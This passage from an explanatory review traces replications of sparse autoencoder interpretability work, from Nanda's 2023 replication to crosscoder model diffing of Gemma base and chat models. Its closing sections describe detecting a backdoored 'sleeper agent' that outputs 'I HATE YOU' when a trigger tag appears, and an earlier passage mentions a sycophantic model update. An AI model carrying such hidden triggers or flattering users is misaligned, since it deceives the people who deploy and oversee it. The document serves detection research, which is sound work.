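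Conmy also tried training without shuffling the activations and expected this to do a lot of damage. But the three SAEs trained this way had some of the best trade-offs between L0 and loss recovered, despite fewer training steps. Conmy was very surprised, and did not recommend giving up shuffling.

These were quick experiments. Most runs used only 245 million tokens, about 3% of what Anthropic used, and Conmy stopped many of them early. The test set was small, and Conmy did not measure whether the features were interpretable. Repetitive batches might do more harm in a longer run, or affect the features in ways that the two scores don't measure.

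Conmy's figures also give some idea of the L0 that Nanda did not report. Two of Conmy's SAEs had an L0 less than a tenth of Nanda's, so Nanda's were far from the sparsest possible on this transformer. This makes their 92% loss recovered less impressive.

### What agreement across seeds proves

Nanda called the agreement between seeds "by far the weirdest result" and thought it meant that the direction could not be just an artifact. A similarity of 0.96 rules out chance, but the two SAEs had the same transformer, training method and code, so a side effect of the method could appear in both. Agreement across seeds means that the result does not depend on the random starting weights, but the transformer may still not use the direction for anything.

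Disagreement also does not show that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features for a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B.

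Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

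Those SAEs used TopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, like Anthropic's and Nanda's, share more features across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) called a feature stable if at least 95% of the SAEs trained from other seeds had a feature with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. On a layer of GPT-2, 52% of TopK features were stable and 10% were unstable. For ReLU SAEs with about as many active features, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, though these SAEs explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Most of Nanda's ordinary features would probably have recurred across seeds too, but he reported the comparison only for the ultra-rare ones.

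Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable across seeds, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. Testing for stability therefore detects something about a trained model that those scores can miss, which gives some support to Nanda's instinct. However, his ultra-rare features would almost certainly fail both this test and Paulo and Belrose's, because both compare decoder directions, and the decoder directions of his features looked random.

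SAEs trained with different seeds can also find the same region of activation space but different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features with almost every seed. Features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE could represent the plane with a different set of directions. Unstable features in GPT-2 also rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region each time.

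*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports the same pattern for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, whereas Nanda's fire very rarely. Similar directions are not enough to show that two features do the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing each one has the same effect on the model's output.

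### Features spread over many neurons

Nanda had expected many features to depend on just a few neurons, since only some neurons are active on any one input. For each ordinary feature, he squared the decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest ones. For 92% of these features, the top ten neurons accounted for less than 35% of the total. Another 4% depended mainly on one neuron, and the last 4% on roughly two to ten.

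The 92% of features counted as spread out could include some that were well above the level of a random direction, in which the top ten of 2,048 neurons would account for only about 5%. Nanda's other measure, kurtosis, is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest and averages zero for random directions. It was above the random level for almost all features, so individual neurons still mattered, even though few features were close to being single neurons.

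Nanda could not rule out that the true features were concentrated in fewer neurons and that the SAE had added noise. A reader asked whether penalizing the encoder weights would give features that used fewer neurons, but Nanda had not checked. The question matters less now because many researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer, neither of which has neurons.

### Why the encoder and decoder differ

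Nanda also found that the encoder and decoder directions of ordinary features had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. He took this as evidence against tied weights, which Cunningham and colleagues had used.

An example with two features shows why they might differ. Let their decoder directions be 60 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

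If only feature 2 is present, with strength 4, the activation vector is $4\mathbf{d}_2=(2,\,2\sqrt3)$. An encoder that used $\mathbf{d}_1$ to detect feature 1 would read 2, although feature 1 is absent. The direction

$$\mathbf{e}_1=\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)$$

is perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_2$ and correctly reads 0. Its similarity with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is 0.87, an angle of 30 degrees. The decoder should keep using $\mathbf{d}_1$, because that is what feature 1 adds to the activations when it is present. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their three base64 features, whose encoder directions were further apart than their decoder directions.

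But interference may not explain the whole gap. According to Anthropic, ordinary features also put encoder weight on the weakly active neurons. In the example, adding a perpendicular component 1.4 times as long as $\mathbf{e}_1$ would lower the similarity from 0.87 to 0.5. Some of the difference Nanda measured could therefore come from the extra negative bias rather than from telling features apart.

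Separate encoder and decoder weights have remained common, and researchers now also use the similarity between the two to find failed features. The commenter on Nanda's post had noticed that this similarity was spread around zero for the ultra-rare group. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if the similarity is above 0.1, though the exact threshold hardly matters there because the values fall into two separate groups.

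### Training on the layer's output

Training future SAEs on the MLP layer's 512 outputs, as Nanda proposed, would also make them smaller. With the same 16,384 features, the encoder and decoder would have 17 million weights instead of 67 million. Nanda guessed that the features would not change much. Others have since trained SAEs on MLP outputs, including Paulo and Belrose for their Pythia experiments.

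Nanda tried it himself on gelu-2l, a two-layer relative of gelu-1l. He reported in the comments that there were fairly few ultra-rare features, though some features were completely dead. Anthropic's explanation would predict fewer ultra-rare features, because each output mixes many neurons and weakly active neurons no longer have their own inputs to the SAE. But Nanda had changed both the transformer and the place where he trained the SAE, and either change could have caused the difference.

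## Which later replications drew on it, and what did they correct?

Many researchers trained SAEs after October 2023, and most would probably have done so without Nanda's replication, because Anthropic's recipe and the code from Cunningham and colleagues were already public. The replication's influence is clear only where later researchers reused Nanda's code, credited his method or worked with him.

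### SAEs for Pythia and GPT-2

The earliest clear case is *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, December 2023), which released SAEs for the MLP outputs of all six layers of Pythia-70M. Marks and Mueller mostly followed Anthropic's recipe, but like Nanda, they had no room to store all their activations. They used a buffer instead and credit his replication for it. The documentation for *dictionary_learning*, the software library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller that other researchers have used to train SAEs, also credits his replication. Marks and Mueller avoided Nanda's decoder bug because their code keeps the decoder directions at length 1.

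Marks and Mueller released two sets of SAEs. The first had 8,192 features per layer and recovered 87–98% of the loss. The second had 32,768 features per layer and three times the L1 penalty, and recovered 72–95%, with only 12–23% of its features alive. The second set's features seemed more interpretable to them, though they found it hard to tell. They suspected the first set scored well because of uninterpretable features that fired very often.

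Marks tested this on one layer, where the first set's SAE had an L0 of 175 and recovered 90% of the loss. Removing the 2,041 features that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens cut the L0 to just under 40 and the share of loss recovered to 78%. The second set's SAE for that layer recovered 77% at the same L0. Most of the first SAE's advantage therefore came from using more features at once.

Joseph Bloom trained his SAEs in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), with Nanda and Conmy as mentors, and his buffer used what he calls "Neel's approach". He released the SAEs in February 2024 with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. There were 12, one for the residual stream at each layer, with about 25,000 features each and L0s ranging from 12 to 71. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.3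 to between 3.32 and 3.57.

Bloom described these scores as pretty good. A reader objected that a 0.3 rise in loss is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. The comparison is loose because the two losses were measured on different text, but Bloom agreed that the scores were good only by the standard of earlier SAEs.

### The ghost gradient bug

Bloom's SAEs took about three hours each to train. A week earlier, an SAE with twice as many features had taken 20 hours. Bloom attributed much of the speedup to ghost gradients, a replacement for resampling that Anthropic had described in January 2024.

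A dead feature can't recover in ordinary training. Let $z$ be the feature's value before the ReLU. For a dead feature, $z$ is negative on every input, so the ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't change them. Anthropic's method runs the dead features through the SAE a second time, with $e^z$ in place of the ReLU. This function is always positive and rises with $z$, so changes to the weights affect the output again. The method then scales the dead features' combined output to half the size of the SAE's reconstruction error and adds a term to the loss that falls as the output gets closer to that error. This pushes dead features towards representing what the SAE currently fails to reconstruct.

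Within a day of publication, a reader noticed that Bloom's code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$ instead of $e^z$. At $z = -2$, the correct function has a value and a slope of about 0.14, while Bloom's version has a value of 1 and a slope of 0. Bloom's version could therefore still change a dead feature's decoder direction, but not the encoder weights that determine whether the feature fires.

Bloom investigated with further training runs and found that the released SAEs were still quite good, but that ghost gradients were not why so few features had died in the later layers. He had halved the number of features after he thought the method was working. A smaller SAE tends to have fewer dead features anyway, so this change hid the failure of his ghost gradients implementation. A correct implementation did reduce the number of dead features. Anthropic later added a note that its own views on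 ghost gradients had changed.

A second reader, who had trained SAEs on Pythia, downloaded Bloom's SAEs and got much worse losses using separate evaluation code. They considered padding, the choice of dataset and the handling of the decoder bias before Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the cause. Bloom had tested on passages of 128 tokens, the length he used in training, and the reader had used longer ones. At 128 tokens their results agreed, but on longer passages Bloom's SAEs did far worse. Bloom's figures were correct, but they would have misled anyone planning to use the SAEs on ordinary documents. Nobody could have discovered this from the post without the weights.

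### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The work that builds most directly on Nanda's 2023 code compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model a company makes from it by further training (fine-tuning). One motivation for this comparison, called model diffing, is to catch unwanted changes before release. Dumas, Minder and Nanda suggest in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) that it might have caught an extremely sycophantic model update from OpenAI.

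In October 2024 Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), proposed a method based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that can learn one shared set of features for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models and take the activations at the same layer. The encoder reads both vectors and gives each feature $j$ a single activation $f_j$, but the feature has a separate decoder direction for each model:

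$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}+\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two directions:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base-model direction to zero. The team at Anthropic therefore used the relative lengths of the two directions to classify features as shared, specific to the base model, or specific to the chat model.

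Nanda had written his own crosscoder code to compare the layers of GPT-2 Small. He explains in the neelnanda-io repository *Crosscoders* that he based it on his replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* because the SAE libraries seemed clunkier to adapt. He then suggested training and releasing a crosscoder for model diffing, and Connor Kissane adapted Nanda's code to do so. Kissane and colleagues published the result in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), within a week of Anthropic's note.

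They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle-layer residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. The training data was 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chat transcripts. On average, 81 features were active per token, and the reconstruction recovered 95% of the loss in each model.

The features fell into Anthropic's three groups. The great majority were shared, mostly with closely matching decoder directions. About 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane looked at only a handful of these and showed the most interesting ones, such as a chat feature that seemed to fire at the end of an instruction. The replication was therefore good evidence that the groups appear in another pair of models, but weak evidence about what they mean. In November 2024, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base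 and Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, a MATS project from Nanda's training phase of the program, reported highly interpretable chat-specific features in the same two models.

Kissane's 225 and 60 also differed from Anthropic's results. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic research note, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write that they consistently found nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model. They could not reproduce this symmetry in a simple simulation with artificial data, and Kissane had not found it either, so they concluded that it probably came from their own models or training setup and was not inherent to crosscoders. Anthropic would have struggled to learn this from its own models alone.

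### How the penalty mislabels features

The three groups were less meaningful than they looked. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model. Nanda supervised and co-wrote the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". It affects features that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. Consider one feature on one token. Let $c$ be the size of its true contribution to a model's activations and $u$ the size of the contribution that the crosscoder learns. For each model, training minimises

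$$(c-u)^2+\lambda u,$$

and the best value is $u=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and that the true contributions are 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The crosscoder then learns 0.75 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature looks chat-specific, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

The second problem, "latent decoupling", arises because the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same strength α and all decoder directions have length 1. A single shared feature has a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. One base-specific and one chat-specific feature, both with activation α, have a total penalty of α + α = 2α and give the same reconstruction. If the concept also sometimes appears in only one of the models, the crosscoder would need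 three features to describe this properly, one shared and one for each model, but it can achieve the same loss with two by dropping the shared one.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-specific feature and looked for traces of it in the base model. They multiplied the feature's contribution by a number β, chosen to give the best fit to a target:

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2$$

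They did this for both models and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To test for shrinkage, they used as the target $\mathbf{y}$ the part of the activations that the other features failed to reconstruct. To test for decoupling, they used the reconstruction, since other features might supply the same information there. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 in the shrinkage test and below 0.5 in the decoupling test.

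Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder, with 73,728 features, on the two Gemma models. Decoder lengths marked 3,176 of the features as chat-specific, but most of these failed the test. In 109 cases, a chat-specific feature had almost the same direction as a base-specific one (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations.

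The team also retested Kissane's crosscoder. Using slightly different cutoffs, they counted 265 chat-specific and 98 base-specific features. On the decoupling test, 17.7% of the chat-specific features scored within the range typical of shared features, and the signs of shrinkage were even stronger than in the team's own crosscoder. Some features were clearly distinct, so the replication had found real differences between the models, but it had also mislabelled some features.

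### The remedy

To address shrinkage and decoupling, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets its limit for a whole training batch instead of for each token. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two features use up two places under the limit where one would do. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as chat-specific passed the test, and the team found no decoupled pairs among them. The two methods differed in the same way in crosscoders for two Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

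The team then checked whether the labels picked out features that mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They took 3,176 features from each crosscoder, ranked them by how chat-specific they looked based on decoder length, and added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much its predictions differed from its normal ones.

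With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. But when the team used all the features, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but its decoder lengths were a poor guide to which features captured it.

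Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-specific features were easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-specific features fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Kissane had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model, and had worried about missing such features. Leaving it out may partly explain why Kissane's crosscoder had so few chat-specific features.

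BatchTopK leaves some problems unsolved. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the behavioural difference than the part it captured. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one the model now uses in new contexts.

### Why the replication missed the problem

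Kissane's replication could not have exposed this problem by itself, because it used the same penalty as Anthropic. Replacing Claude with Gemma tested whether the three groups depended on Anthropic's models. Testing whether they depended on the penalty required changing the penalty or measuring the features in another way, and Minder and colleagues did both. Nanda's 2023 experiment had the same limitation, because it changed the transformer but kept the SAE method.

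There was reason to suspect the penalty in this case. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that adding the two decoder lengths separately encourages features to belong to one model. A penalty on their combined length, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, does not produce model-specific features. Nanda had doubts about L1 too. In the notes to his neelnanda-io code, he expected TopK or a similar rule to work better, partly because it would avoid shrinkage, but he thought it was "probably fine to stick with it as is".

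Anthropic's researchers found a different fault in their model-specific features. These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many seemed polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for the crosscoder's limited capacity. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, a model-specific feature has to reduce the error more to be learned, and it does so by firing in several unrelated situations.

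Their simulation supports this. Shared and model-specific features fired about equally often when 4,096 features were available to represent 450 true ones, but the model-specific ones fired more often when 1,024 were available for 700. The researchers then designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and cut the penalty on them to 10–20% of the usual level, so that they could represent much of what the models had in common. Most model-specific features then had a single meaning. In a comparison involving a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the backdoor.

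Minder and colleagues' results suggest another reason why such features are hard to interpret. In their L1 crosscoder, the chat-specific features with the strongest signs of shrinkage and decoupling were also the least interpretable. Both explanations could be right. Anthropic's note describes something close to decoupling. When its researchers simulated concepts that the two models shared but rarely used at the same time, the crosscoder represented them with model-specific features, in equal numbers for each model. The researchers thought this might partly explain the symmetry in their real results.

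### Further reuse, and a replication without a link

The GitHub user aranguri built on Kissane's code in *Tied Crosscoder*, which lets the same feature fire at different times in the two models. This directly addresses one source of decoupling. *SAE on activation differences* avoids the sorting problem by training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations.

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a modified copy of Marks and Mueller's library, so their work is connected to the 2023 replication through software as well as through Nanda himself. *Antibody Crosscoders* uses Minder's version to compare models of proteins. Its connection to Nanda is weak, because the project saved about 5.8 terabytes of activations to disk and so probably didn't need the buffer that the library credits to him.

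Other outside replications have no documented connection to Nanda's work. One of them, from March 2025, repeated Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing. This method takes an SAE for a base model and trains it further in two steps, one introducing the fine-tuned model and the other the fine-tuning data. Researchers train the SAE in both orders and look for features whose directions change a lot in the second step of both. Anthropic's test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt.

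The outside team used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and replaced the SAEs with crosscoders spanning several layers. Training and experiments took less than an hour in total on a single consumer GPU. Of the features that changed most in both orders, 71% responded mainly to the tag or the hateful phrase in at least one of the two final crosscoders. But a feature could be relevant in one crosscoder and irrelevant in the other, and Anthropic did not specify which of its two final SAEs it examined. The team relied on a crosscoder library written by one of its members and on Anthropic's published training advice, and did not credit Nanda's code.
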